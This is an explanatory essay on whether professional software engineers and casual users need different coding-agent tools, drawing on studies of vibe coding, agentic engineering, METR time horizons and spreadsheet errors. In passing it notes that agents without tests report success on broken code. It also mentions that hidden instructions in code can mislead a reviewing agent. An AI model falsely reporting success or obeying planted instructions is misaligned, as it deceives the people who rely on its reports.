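# Will professional software engineers need different tools from casual users once coding agents are common?

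## What is agentic coding, and what would count as different tools?

Agentic coding is making or changing software by directing a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, edits code, runs commands and checks the results over many steps. Professional engineers, whose job is to build and maintain software that other people depend on, were among the first to adopt it. They were followed by casual users, who make software for themselves or as a by-product of other work and have no duty to keep it running for anyone else. Many casual users have never learned to program. Both groups now type requests in ordinary language into much the same kind of program. Whether they should keep sharing it depends a good deal on what counts as the program, because a coding agent has several parts and the two groups could share only some of them.

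### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or run anything on its own, so a second program, the harness, does that for it. The harness gives the model a list of actions it may request (such as searching files, showing a file, replacing lines or running a command), carries out each request and returns the result to the model as more text. This cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a closing message instead of another request.

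Suppose a shop owner's stock program leaves the last row off every spreadsheet it exports. The owner describes the problem to the agent and asks for a fix. The agent searches the files for the word "export", reads the two or three that look relevant, finds a loop that stops one row early and corrects it. Then it runs the program's automated tests, which are small pieces of code that check whether the software still works as it should. One test fails because another function relied on the old behaviour, so the agent edits that function too and runs the tests again. They pass, and the agent writes a short report of what it changed.

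The owner can step in at several points. Before work starts, the owner can ask for a plan and correct it. During the work, the harness can pause for permission before each edit or command, or the owner can switch on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking. People who use auto-approve often put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach or damage. The owner can also interrupt at any moment and change the instruction. Afterwards, the owner can review the work by reading the diff, which shows exactly which lines were added, removed or altered, or by exporting a spreadsheet and counting the rows. Reading the diff takes some knowledge of code. An owner who knows only the shop can still count the rows, but that won't show whether the fix broke something on another screen.

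### From autocomplete to agents

In 2021 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot, which guessed the rest of a line or block that a programmer had begun. The programmer accepted or rejected each guess with a keystroke. Chat assistants came next, and programmers began describing what they needed in words and pasting the answer into a file. Agents edit the files directly. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and practitioner sources, describes the same path, from tools that complete a line to tools that plan a task, run commands and change several files with little human input. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates one jump in ability to November 2025, when in his experience the models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 opened up "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems".

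METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the trend by measuring each AI's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time people need for software tasks that the AI solves with 50% probability. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and its successor, two and a half months later, had one of about twelve hours. The second estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

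METR added longer tasks in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Fithian also calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

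A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks. The models did worse when METR tried tasks that a computer can't check. In one, they had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Evidence from everyday work is more sobering, and the best of it comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November on how the company's own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates of how often agents finished a task with no human help:

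| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Watching the training of a model for problems | no figure | 79% (August to mid-October 2026) |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | no figure | 25% (August to mid-October 2026) |

OpenAI, which sells coding agents, cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so some of the rise could come from better delegation rather than better agents. Its researchers also work differently from most people. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, more than a hobbyist could afford, and more than two thirds averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly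 half of tasks* (2026). In OpenAI's figures for the first part of 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

At the 50% success rate that METR uses, agents at OpenAI manage jobs of a few hours, compared with about a week on METR's test. The methods differ too much for an exact ratio, but it seems clear that agents manage shorter jobs at OpenAI than on the test. The gap is starker at a higher success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the longest real tasks agents can complete 80% of the time take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to Faisal's summary. Naam also holds that extrapolations from METR's chart overshoot those figures by 33 and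 41 times. That comparison depends on converting scores from one benchmark into another, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

In late 2026, a coding agent can often do half a day's work alone, but it also often fails, so a person or an automatic check has to determine whether it succeeded.

### "Vibe coding" and "agentic engineering"

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025. In its strict sense, it means accepting an agent's code without reading it and judging it only by whether it seems to work. If something breaks, the user pastes in the error message and tries again.

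The term "vibe coding" spread quickly and became imprecise. A year later the engineer and author Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, complained that it had become a "suitcase term", covering anything from a weekend hack to a disciplined process with human oversight. The academic literature has the same problem, and Siddeeq and colleagues had to work with two definitions. The minimum definition requires only that a person states the aim mainly in natural language and that a language model writes and revises the code. The stricter one adds that the person reads little or none of the code line by line and accepts it mainly on how it behaves. Under the minimum definition, a bank's engineer who checks every line of an agent's work is vibe coding. Figures for how many people vibe code, or how well it goes, therefore mean little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

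Professionals wanted a separate name for their own way of working with coding agents. Willison had proposed "vibe engineering", but Osmani thought it would alarm any executive whose payment system was at stake. In February 2026 Karpathy suggested "agentic engineering", and Osmani adopted the term. In the routine he describes, the engineer first writes a plan, then gives the agent well-defined pieces of it, reviews the result as strictly as a colleague's work and rejects any code they cannot explain. He considers testing the biggest difference from vibe coding, because an agent without tests will report success on broken code.

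That distinction is also becoming less clear. Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, admits that he no longer reads every line his agents write, even for software in live use. He compares this to relying on another team's image-resizing service, where an engineer reads the instructions, uses the service and looks inside only when something goes wrong. But he notes that a coding agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose, and that every unread change that turns out fine makes it easier to trust the agent at the wrong moment. This is one man's account of his own habits, but he had earlier insisted firmly on the distinction.

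Responsibility can still separate the two practices, even if reading the code no longer does. Agentic engineering is professional work with coding agents in which a person stays responsible for the software's quality, security and upkeep. An engineer who only skims a change but must respond if it fails is still doing agentic engineering, though skimming may be unwise.

### Professional and casual as purposes

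Willison judges whether vibe coding is acceptable by who would be hurt by a bug. He accepts it if only the author would be, but calls it grossly irresponsible if the software holds other people's information. The test depends on what the software is for, not on the job title of the person making it. An engineer who writes a script to rename 3,000 holiday photographs, runs it once and deletes it is a casual user for that task. An accountant may build a small program to match invoices with payments, and two months later the firm cannot close its books without it. The accountant has then taken on a professional developer's duty without the training for it, and quite possibly without noticing.

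Cases like the accountant's are probably becoming more common. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, told Axios that he and his students use coding agents to collect data and run statistical analyses (*Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, 2026). OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual non-developers using Codex, the company's coding agent, has grown 137-fold since August 2025, and that non-technical staff at the company regularly use it for automation, debugging and other technical jobs. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that, among business customers, weekly users have grown 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales since February 2026, compared with fivefold in engineering.

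Multiples like these can make growth look large in groups that started with almost no users. Even after a 108-fold rise, lawyers using Codex could still be far fewer than engineers, and a lawyer who opens it may be drafting a document rather than making software. Still, the figures support the claim that a large and growing number of people without "engineer" in their job title have access to a coding agent at work, where other people may come to rely on what they make.

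### The five layers of a coding tool

"Different tools" could mean two products from two companies, or one product with a switch in the settings menu. Looking at the parts of a coding tool separately helps clarify the term.

| Layer | What it is | What a difference here would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI system that writes the code and selects each next action | One model for engineers and another for beginners |
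| Harness | The program around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and permissions | Separate agents with different abilities |
| Interface | What the person sees and handles | A diff in a code editor for one person, a chat window with a live preview for the other |
| Default settings and permissions | What the agent may do without asking, unless someone changes it | Auto-approve on for one group and off for the other |
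| Surrounding infrastructure | The systems that store, check and release the code: version control (a history of every change, from which people can restore an earlier copy), automated tests, code review, and deployment, which puts the software where its users can reach it | Tests and a colleague's approval before release, or a single "publish" button |

The distinction between model and harness matters because changing the harness can greatly change a model's results. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with a different setup, according to an EconoTimes article of 28 October 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is not a coding test, so a gap that large may not appear in software work. Testers of coding agents also report which harness they used. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists scores of 67 for GPT-6 Astra in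 Codex and 70 for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. Rival products can also use the same model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the makers of another coding agent, Devin, who were adding the model to their own harness that day.

The accountant and an engineer could work at the same firm and use the same model and harness. The engineer works in a code editor, approves risky commands one at a time and reads the diff. The change then has to pass the firm's tests and a colleague's review before it reaches customers. The accountant describes the invoice program in a chat window, looks at a preview and presses "publish". They share a model and harness, but their interfaces, permissions and checks differ. On Saturday, the engineer works on the holiday photographs at home, switches on auto-approve in a sandbox and reads none of the code. The same person is using the same model,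 harness and interface as on Friday, but with different permissions and checks.

The number of products is therefore a poor measure of how different the tools are. A company with one product and two opening screens may offer nearly the same thing as a company with two products built on one model. How hard a difference is to undo matters more. Either person can quickly change a setting, but if the accountant's tool keeps no history of changes, no setting will restore the version that worked yesterday.

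## Why might professionals and casual users need different tools?

Professional engineers and casual users can already share a model and a harness, so the disagreement is mostly about the interface, the permissions and the checks. People who favour separate tools point to the duties of professional work, while those who expect a single tool point to how much of the work the agent can take over. Both sides can cite a long history, since inventors and software companies were promising software without programmers by the early 1980s.

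### The case for separate tools

An engineer's mistake usually harms someone else, such as a customer who is charged twice or a patient whose records leak. Willison (2025), in *Vibe engineering*, described professionals as people who use AI to work faster while staying "proudly and confidently accountable" for the software they produce. To be accountable for software, a person needs to know what changed, who approved it and how to undo it. Someone whose homemade recipe planner breaks can ask the agent to start again without knowing any of this.

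Professional software also has to last. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) cites evidence that professional developers spend more time testing and maintaining code than developing it. To maintain a program, they have to understand why it works the way it does. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this understanding is mainly in programmers' heads, not in the code. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) revisits his view but says that good prose can also carry much of the understanding.

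Agents are also weak at maintaining software. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) reports results from EvoClaw, a benchmark in which agents make a series of changes to the same software, so early mistakes affect later work. Scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% on the series. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a tool for engineers has to account for errors that build up over months.

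Most professionals work in teams on large systems that existed before they joined. They need a shared history of changes, tests that catch changes that break other people's work, and a way for colleagues to object before a change goes live. Willison lists these among the practices that make agents more useful.

Controls that suit professionals could burden a beginner. A diff is little help to someone who can't read code, and a person who doesn't understand a command will probably approve it just to continue. According to the Interaction Design Foundation's *End-User Development*, people who program for themselves usually write code for a short- or medium-term goal and often lack the time or motivation to learn formal methods. They therefore need tools they can learn quickly.

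Willison thinks AI tools "amplify existing expertise", because planning, testing, research and judging what to delegate are already the skills of a senior engineer. In May 2026 he wrote that his conversations with agents would be "moon language" to most people. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) describes an engineer who read little of the code his agents wrote but relied on his knowledge of design, architecture and validation to supervise them. This is a single case, but it suggests that expertise still matters even when an engineer reads little of the code.

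The argument from expertise is weaker than it seems, because a trained analyst and a novice can use the same spreadsheet program and get very different results. Experts need a separate tool only if they need controls that a shared tool can't offer without getting in other users' way, and an extra panel or setting may often be enough. The arguments from responsibility and teamwork are stronger, but they mostly concern permissions and surrounding infrastructure, so they give little reason to build a different model or harness.

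### The case for one tool

If agents handle the implementation, engineers and casual users will both still have to say what they want and judge whether they got it. Cao, who works at an investment firm, takes this idea furthest. He argues that online software freed customers from running their own servers, and that agents will free them from deciding how to produce a result. A person will state the goal and the limits, the agent will write whatever code it needs and throw it away, and the person will check the outcome. Disposable code needs no upkeep, so much of the case for professional tools would disappear. However, the argument is conceptual, and the EvoClaw scores in the same paper show that agents were far from able to manage software that has to last.

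Someone who knows the subject can sometimes judge a result better than a software engineer can. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a physicist who supervised a coding agent and caught an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. A software engineer who didn't know the physics could easily have approved the code.

Another argument is that a general agent can be used for almost any task. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes coding agents as extremely versatile, with uses ranging from vibe coding to architecture discussions and complex debugging. Coding agents may also blur the boundaries between jobs. In interviews for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), people who build software agents described doing work that used to belong to several specialists, and one handled the front end, the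 back end and model training. These people are probably among the first to work this way, so they're a poor guide to how far the change has spread.

A shared tool also helps when software outgrows its original purpose, as the accountant's invoice program did. An engineer can open the program, add tests and continue developing it. If the accountant built it in a beginners' product instead, the engineer may have to rebuild it elsewhere before anyone can maintain it.

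The boldest argument is that people will stop reading code altogether. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) lists four goals of review by colleagues: finding defects, enforcing a consistent style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Monperrus argues that agents can now meet all four at lower cost. If people must approve the code agents write, he expects the queue to grow and reviewers to approve changes without checking them carefully.

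*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives some support to Monperrus's doubts about human reviewers. It reports that a person working alone finds only 20% to 40% of the errors when inspecting code. But Monperrus presents no new data showing that agents do better in practice. He acknowledges that a reviewing agent may share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code, and that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in the code itself. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. Those exceptions are mostly professional work, so even if he is right about routine changes, engineers would need an approval step that most casual users would not.

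### Is an agent like a compiler?

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers once wrote code much closer to those instructions, but few now look at what their compiler produces. Roger Clarke, in a history of programming languages, writes that programmers using the higher-level languages of the 1970s were much more productive and needed less skill than with assembly language. If agents are the next step in this progression, hardly anyone will read today's source code either. A tool built around diffs would then look as specialised as one for inspecting machine code.

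Coding agents differ from compilers in that they take requests in English, which is less precise than source code. The rules of a programming language largely fix what a program means, so a programmer can work out from the source what the program should do. A request such as "Email customers whose orders are late" leaves open whether an order is late when it misses its dispatch date or its delivery date, and whether a customer who has already complained should get the email too. Two agents could build different programs that both fit the request.

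The problem is worse because models' output varies. *Imprompt* (2026), which presents a language for programming with prompts, reports that its two compilers can behave differently on the same program. But even a model that gave the same answer every time could misinterpret "late."

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, show what it would take to make the analogy hold. In their system, the programmer writes only a formal specification, which is a list of precise conditions that the output must meet. A language model writes the code and a mathematical proof that the code meets them, and a separate program checks the proof. The model must also prove that the specification allows only one answer. If pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and q(x, a) means that output a meets the conditions for x, the requirement is:

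**If pre(x), q(x, a) and q(x, b) are all true, then a = b.**

The model must also prove that at least one acceptable output exists for every valid input.

The specification for a function that finds the largest number in a list has two conditions: the answer must be in the list, and no number in the list may exceed it. For the list 3, 8, 5, only 8 meets both. Without the first condition, 9 would also be correct, and without the second, so would 3. The system would reject either incomplete version as ambiguous. Once the proofs pass, nobody needs to read the code to know what it will output, and the model can rewrite the code at any time.

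The guarantee covers what the program outputs but not how fast it runs, and it depends on the proof checker being sound. A specification can also be perfectly precise and still describe the wrong rule for late orders. For tool design, the bigger problem is that someone has to write the specification. Henniger and colleagues say that the difference between a specification language and a programming language becomes "essentially meaningless" in their system. People can safely stop reading the code only if they write something close to code, and engineers are much better prepared to do that than casual users.

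Ordinary prose is sometimes precise enough to specify a program. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) started with a 926-word description of a coding agent. Claude Code built the agent, which then built a working version of itself from the same description. He concludes that the specification should be kept and that the code is replaceable. But he is a software researcher describing a kind of program he knows well. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) similarly argues that a request that spells out interfaces, exceptions and acceptance tests is already a specification, even if it looks like a chat message.

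For a casual user, using a coding agent is more like hiring a contractor than using a compiler. Clients rarely read a contractor's code, but they expect the contractor to ask what a word like "late" means and to fix mistakes afterwards. An agent can ask, but it can't take responsibility for the result. People who don't read the code therefore need another way to find out what the agent guessed, such as a plain list of its assumptions. Engineers would benefit from the same list. The compiler analogy is a poor reason to stop checking an agent's work, but that doesn't prove that professionals and casual users need separate tools.

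### Programming for oneself

People who weren't professional programmers were writing programs long before coding agents, and researchers call much of what they do end-user programming. Ko and colleagues define it by purpose, not skill, as programming done mainly to get a result for personal use, so an engineer's script for renaming holiday photographs counts. An engineer who shares such a script with coworkers has to plan for their needs too, and the work starts to become professional. Ko and colleagues treat this as a continuum, since no clear line separates a program for five people from one for fifty.

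They summarise the usual differences in practice, which they describe as coarse:

| Activity | Professional programming | End-user programming |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the program should do | Explicit | Implicit |
| Specifying how it should work | Explicit | Implicit |
| Reusing existing code | Planned | Unplanned |
| Testing | Cautious | Overconfident |
| Fixing faults | Systematic | Opportunistic |

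Ko and colleagues favour tools that build checking into what people already do, rather than expecting everyone to work like an engineer. One example is a spreadsheet that tracks which inputs have worked and which have failed as the user edits it. The same ideas now apply to agents. *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people who use coding agents to make their own assistive software, treats this as a form of end-user programming.

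Defining the two groups by purpose is awkward for anyone who wants to sell one product to "developers" and another to "everyone else", because those labels are based on occupation.

### Forty years of programming without programmers

*THE LAST ONE*, a 1981 article about a program generator of the same name, promised bug-free code in minutes and said ordinary people could put their ideas on a computer without "experts" or "the rigours of learning to program". A year later, James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*. In a blog post, Willison (2025) quotes Martin's prediction that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers" because there would be too few programmers.

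Some users did build serious systems. EDP Analyzer (1983), a trade publication, described a department that used FOCUS, a high-level language for working with data, to replace its account analysis system. The team had already built several smaller systems and had in effect become the department's own developers. Although they were not professional developers, they took a professional's precaution and ran the new system alongside the old one for about six months before switching the old one off.

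The anthropologist Bonnie Nardi made the classic argument for separate tools in *A Small Matter of Programming* (1993). She wrote that programmers like computers because they get to program, while end users like them because they get their work done. She thought this called for "an entirely different set of tools". Her models were spreadsheets, statistical packages and computer-aided design programs, which offer operations suited to particular kinds of work and let people do something useful after a few hours of instruction. She also objected to calling end users "casual". Chemists, librarians and accountants made serious use of computers, and someone who will never maintain software for others may still badly need the right answer.

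Coding agents weaken part of Nardi's argument for specialised tools. She favoured them because general programming languages were hard to learn, and an agent lets people use those languages without learning them. She also observed that designers can never anticipate everything users will need, which favours a general tool. But her view that tools should build on what people know about their own work still applies. It supports interfaces designed around invoices or patient records, even if the agent underneath is the same.

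Sharing a tool had advantages too. Nardi and Miller found in *An Ethnographic Study of Distributed Problem Solving in Spreadsheet Development* that people with different levels of programming skill and subject knowledge had worked together on nearly all the workplace spreadsheets they studied. Colleagues helped each other informally, which is easier when everyone can open the same file.

Spreadsheets also provide the best evidence of what goes wrong. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) collected audits of 367 spreadsheets in real use, which found errors in 24% of them. But many of the older audits used weak methods or counted only large errors. The audits from 1997 onwards found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets. By 2016, Panko had collected 85 intensive inspections, including many of the same ones, and 94% found errors.

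The people who made these spreadsheets made errors at roughly the same rate as professional programmers. In laboratory studies, they got 3.9% of cells wrong, while large collections of industrial code inspections found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. If a result depends on 100 cells, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 3.9% per cell, it is about 98%.

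Professional programmers tested their work more than spreadsheet makers did. In Panko's 2000 review, formal testing took about a third of all software development effort and reduced errors to between 0.1% and 0.3% of lines. Spreadsheet makers rarely tested, and they were overconfident: in one experiment, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% had made one. A common check was to see whether the results looked reasonable. Panko called this a "whiskey cure", meaning a popular remedy that doesn't work, and vibe coding relies on much the same check.

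For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007), Powell, Lawson and Baker audited 25 spreadsheets from volunteers at five organisations and confirmed each error with the spreadsheet's creator. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. The other 16 had 117 in total, 47 of which didn't affect any result. The largest error was over $100 million. The spreadsheets didn't seem to be better when more depended on them. A staffing rota for a medical practice was almost perfect, while spreadsheets for tax liabilities in the billions were complex and error-prone. If people don't reliably take more care when more depends on their work, some of the most important work will go unchecked when a tool leaves every check up to them.

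These error rates don't carry over directly to agents, which may make fewer slips such as pointing a formula at the wrong cell. But such slips made up only 23% of the errors in one of Panko's experiments. Faulty logic accounted for 45% and omissions for 31%. An agent may not notice when its user forgets to mention a cost.

Low-code tools let people assemble programs from templates. O'Reilly's *Low-Code and the Democratization of Programming* describes a multi-billion-dollar industry that promised programming for anyone, and predicts that programmers' roles will change but not disappear. Ko and colleagues cite a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work, many of whom would write formulas or queries.

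This history gives good support to two expectations: easier tools will bring in many more people, and those people will make errors they don't notice. It gives weaker support to a third, that the profession will survive, because agents can do a good deal of a professional's work, whereas spreadsheets and program generators couldn't do most of it. Agents make software cheaper to build, but Malo and colleagues also count the costs of checking, moving data, hosting, maintenance and failure, and say it is unclear how far agents reduce them. They cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents. But purchased software's share of US investment grew, so any move away from buying is hard to see in the wider market.

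### What each side predicts

Both sides can accept that engineers and casual users will have different interfaces. They disagree about whether the differences will last as agents improve, and about how much the tools will differ beyond the interface.

| Question | If the two groups need separate tools | If one tool can serve both |
|---|---|---|
| How will experienced developers work? | They will keep using detailed plans, diffs and tests, and get worse results without them | They will read less code as agents improve, with no loss of quality |
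| How will people without programming training do? | Their first versions will work, but security and upkeep will remain serious problems | They will approach engineers' results on problems they understand well |
| How much will programming experience matter? | Experts will keep a large advantage that depends on specialist controls | The advantage will shrink, or will depend on knowledge that needs no special controls |
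| What will companies sell? | Products will grow apart, with different agents and infrastructure | Products will share an agent and differ mainly in settings and screens |
| What happens when a personal program becomes important to others? | An engineer will have to move it to a professional tool | The same tool will add tests, review and stricter permissions |

The case for one tool is partly a forecast, so the age of the evidence matters. A 2025 study in which engineers read every diff describes how they worked with that year's agents. The same finding in late 2026, with much stronger agents, would count more against a single tool.

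## How do experienced developers work with coding agents?

In 2025, experienced developers mostly gave agents small pieces of work and checked each one. In records from 2026, agents write far more of the code and run with fewer approvals, but their users still stop or correct them constantly. The earlier evidence comes mainly from watching and questioning professionals and the later evidence mostly from automatic logs, so some of the contrast may come from the methods rather than from a change in how people work.

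### Small steps and close checks

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues studied developers with at least three years of professional experience. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers work for 45 minutes each, interviewed them afterwards, and surveyed 99 others. The 13 chose their own tasks, from debugging a company's test suite to building a card game, and used their usual tools, mainly Cursor and Claude Code.

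The developers gave the agent little to do at a time. The median was 1.8 steps per prompt, where a step is a single instruction or item on a to-do list. Two developers worked with agents to write plans of more than 70 steps, but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Another wanted users of his program to be able to score annotations from 1 to 4. His prompt set out the whole job (change the data type, add keyboard shortcuts, show the scores on screen) and then told the agent to do only the first step.

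How closely they read the code depended on how well they knew the subject. Nine developers worked within their expertise and carefully reviewed every change. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code, though they watched the agent's decisions and what the program did. Two of those three refused extra software packages that the agent tried to install, and the third used a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and looking inside it. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain a codebase he didn't know. (The paper is inconsistent about one of the nine, who also appears in a list of people working outside their field.)

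The three developers with unfamiliar tasks worked somewhat like casual users, since they judged the software largely by what it did. But they knew enough about software in general to be suspicious of an unexpected package. In the survey, 65 of the 99 respondents said their existing expertise was critical to using agents well.

Huang and colleagues also counted how many respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for an agent:

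| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Boilerplate (routine code that many programs need) | 25 | 0 |
| Writing documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Writing code that needs no checking or changes | 5 | 23 |
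| Fitting in with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and other domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

The counts come from open-ended answers, so a low count means only that few people mentioned the task. No respondent thought agents were suitable for fully autonomous work.

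The survey deliberately sought out enthusiasts. The researchers invited 4,141 GitHub users who had been active in AI-related projects; 249 responded, and 99 remained after screening. Their high rating for enjoyment, 5.1 out of 6, is therefore weak evidence about developers in general. The negative counts are more persuasive because they come from people who like agents. Almost all the participants were men, and most of the 13 came through the researchers' own networks. People may also check code more carefully when a researcher is watching.

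The findings on complex tasks date from 2025. Developers in the observed sessions used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which came before the jump in ability that Willison dates to November of that year. There were already exceptions, such as a developer who finished a migration in three days with agents and thought it would have taken him about two weeks without them. Huang and colleagues accept that newer models may change which tasks are suitable for agents and reduce the need to read every line. But they expect developers to keep supervising agents, because professional software still has to meet the needs of the people who depend on it.

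### What changes when the agent takes over

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on what developers gain and lose by delegating to a coding agent. In April and May 2025, 20 students worked for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent. Copilot offered suggestions and chat, but the students had to run commands themselves. Three quarters of the students reported at least three years of professional programming. All used Copilot every week, and none had used an agent before. Each student did the same type of task with both tools: fixing a bug in a large project, adding a feature to one, or writing a program to gather and analyse data from the web.

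The students solved 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent, or about five correct solutions against twelve. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time. For the correct solutions, students spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent.

The Copilot time covers the whole task, while the agent time covers only the periods when the student was reading results or writing instructions. With the agent's working time included, the average was 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore saved students about half their time but didn't finish the job any sooner.

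Much of the saving came from chores that the agent mostly did itself. With Copilot, students had to install the right software, run the program and copy error messages into the chat, and one spent about eight minutes on the installation alone. Because the agent did most of this work, it was harder to follow, and one student had to ask whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better, though the overall result fell just short of statistical significance. The students tended to prefer to keep using Copilot, despite the agent's better results.

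Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The students were also new to agents, so the experiment can't show whether practice makes the agent's work easier to follow.

### Agents write more of the code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of everyday work from developers who had installed a logging tool made by a company called Entire. The tool saves each conversation with an agent, links it to a commit (a saved set of changes), and records which lines came from the agent and which from the person. The September 2026 version covers almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users in more than 700 public repositories, or stored projects.

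The researchers divided the sessions into three modes according to who wrote the committed code:

| | Human-only | Collaborative | "Vibe coding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's share of committed lines | 0% | Above 0% but below 99% | At least 99% |
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent-written lines that reached a commit | Not applicable | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median cost of the agent per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
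| Median session time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Security warnings introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which agents wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. This doesn't necessarily contradict the title of Huang's paper, because SWE-chat counts a session as "vibe coding" if the agent wrote the code, whether or not a person read it. Five of the nine careful reviewers in Huang's study made their corrections by prompting the agent rather than editing the code. Their sessions could easily count as vibe coding even though they read every change, while someone who retypes a few lines and ignores the rest would count as collaborating. The trend therefore shows that people are typing less code, but not whether they are reading less of it.

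Between its April and September versions, the collection grew from 205 to 707 repositories, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Some of the rise in agent-written code could come from new participants with different habits. Better models are another likely cause, and the data can't show how much each contributed.

SWE-chat covers people who work on public projects, chose to install a new tool and agreed to publish their sessions. They are probably more technical than most casual users, but the researchers didn't select them by job or experience, so they aren't a sample of professional engineers. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own codebase, and the dataset doesn't include private company software.

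Developers used agents for many tasks besides writing code. Requests to understand existing code made up 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for requests to create new code. This helps explain the human-only sessions, in which people used an agent to investigate a problem or manage files and then wrote the committed code themselves.

### What people kept, and what it cost

People threw away a lot of what the agents wrote. Across the collaborative and vibe-coding sessions, 59.4% of agent-written lines reached a commit, up from 44.3% in the April version. People deleted most of the rest. The true survival rate is probably lower, because a session may never enter the collection if someone abandons all of its output. The rate was higher for vibe coding, at 65.0%, but Baumann and colleagues don't claim to know whether the agent wrote better code or the person was less strict.

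Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Including interruptions while the agent was working, the total was 50.2%. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, where a turn is one request and the work that follows. The turn figures cover Claude Code only. Pushback was similar in all three modes, so people who left the writing to the agent were still paying attention.

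But people can pay attention without reading code. Pushback includes messages such as "it still doesn't work", which anyone can send after trying the program. Strict vibe coding consists mostly of reporting errors to the agent. An AI model also classified the messages, and on a test set it agreed with human judges only 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback.

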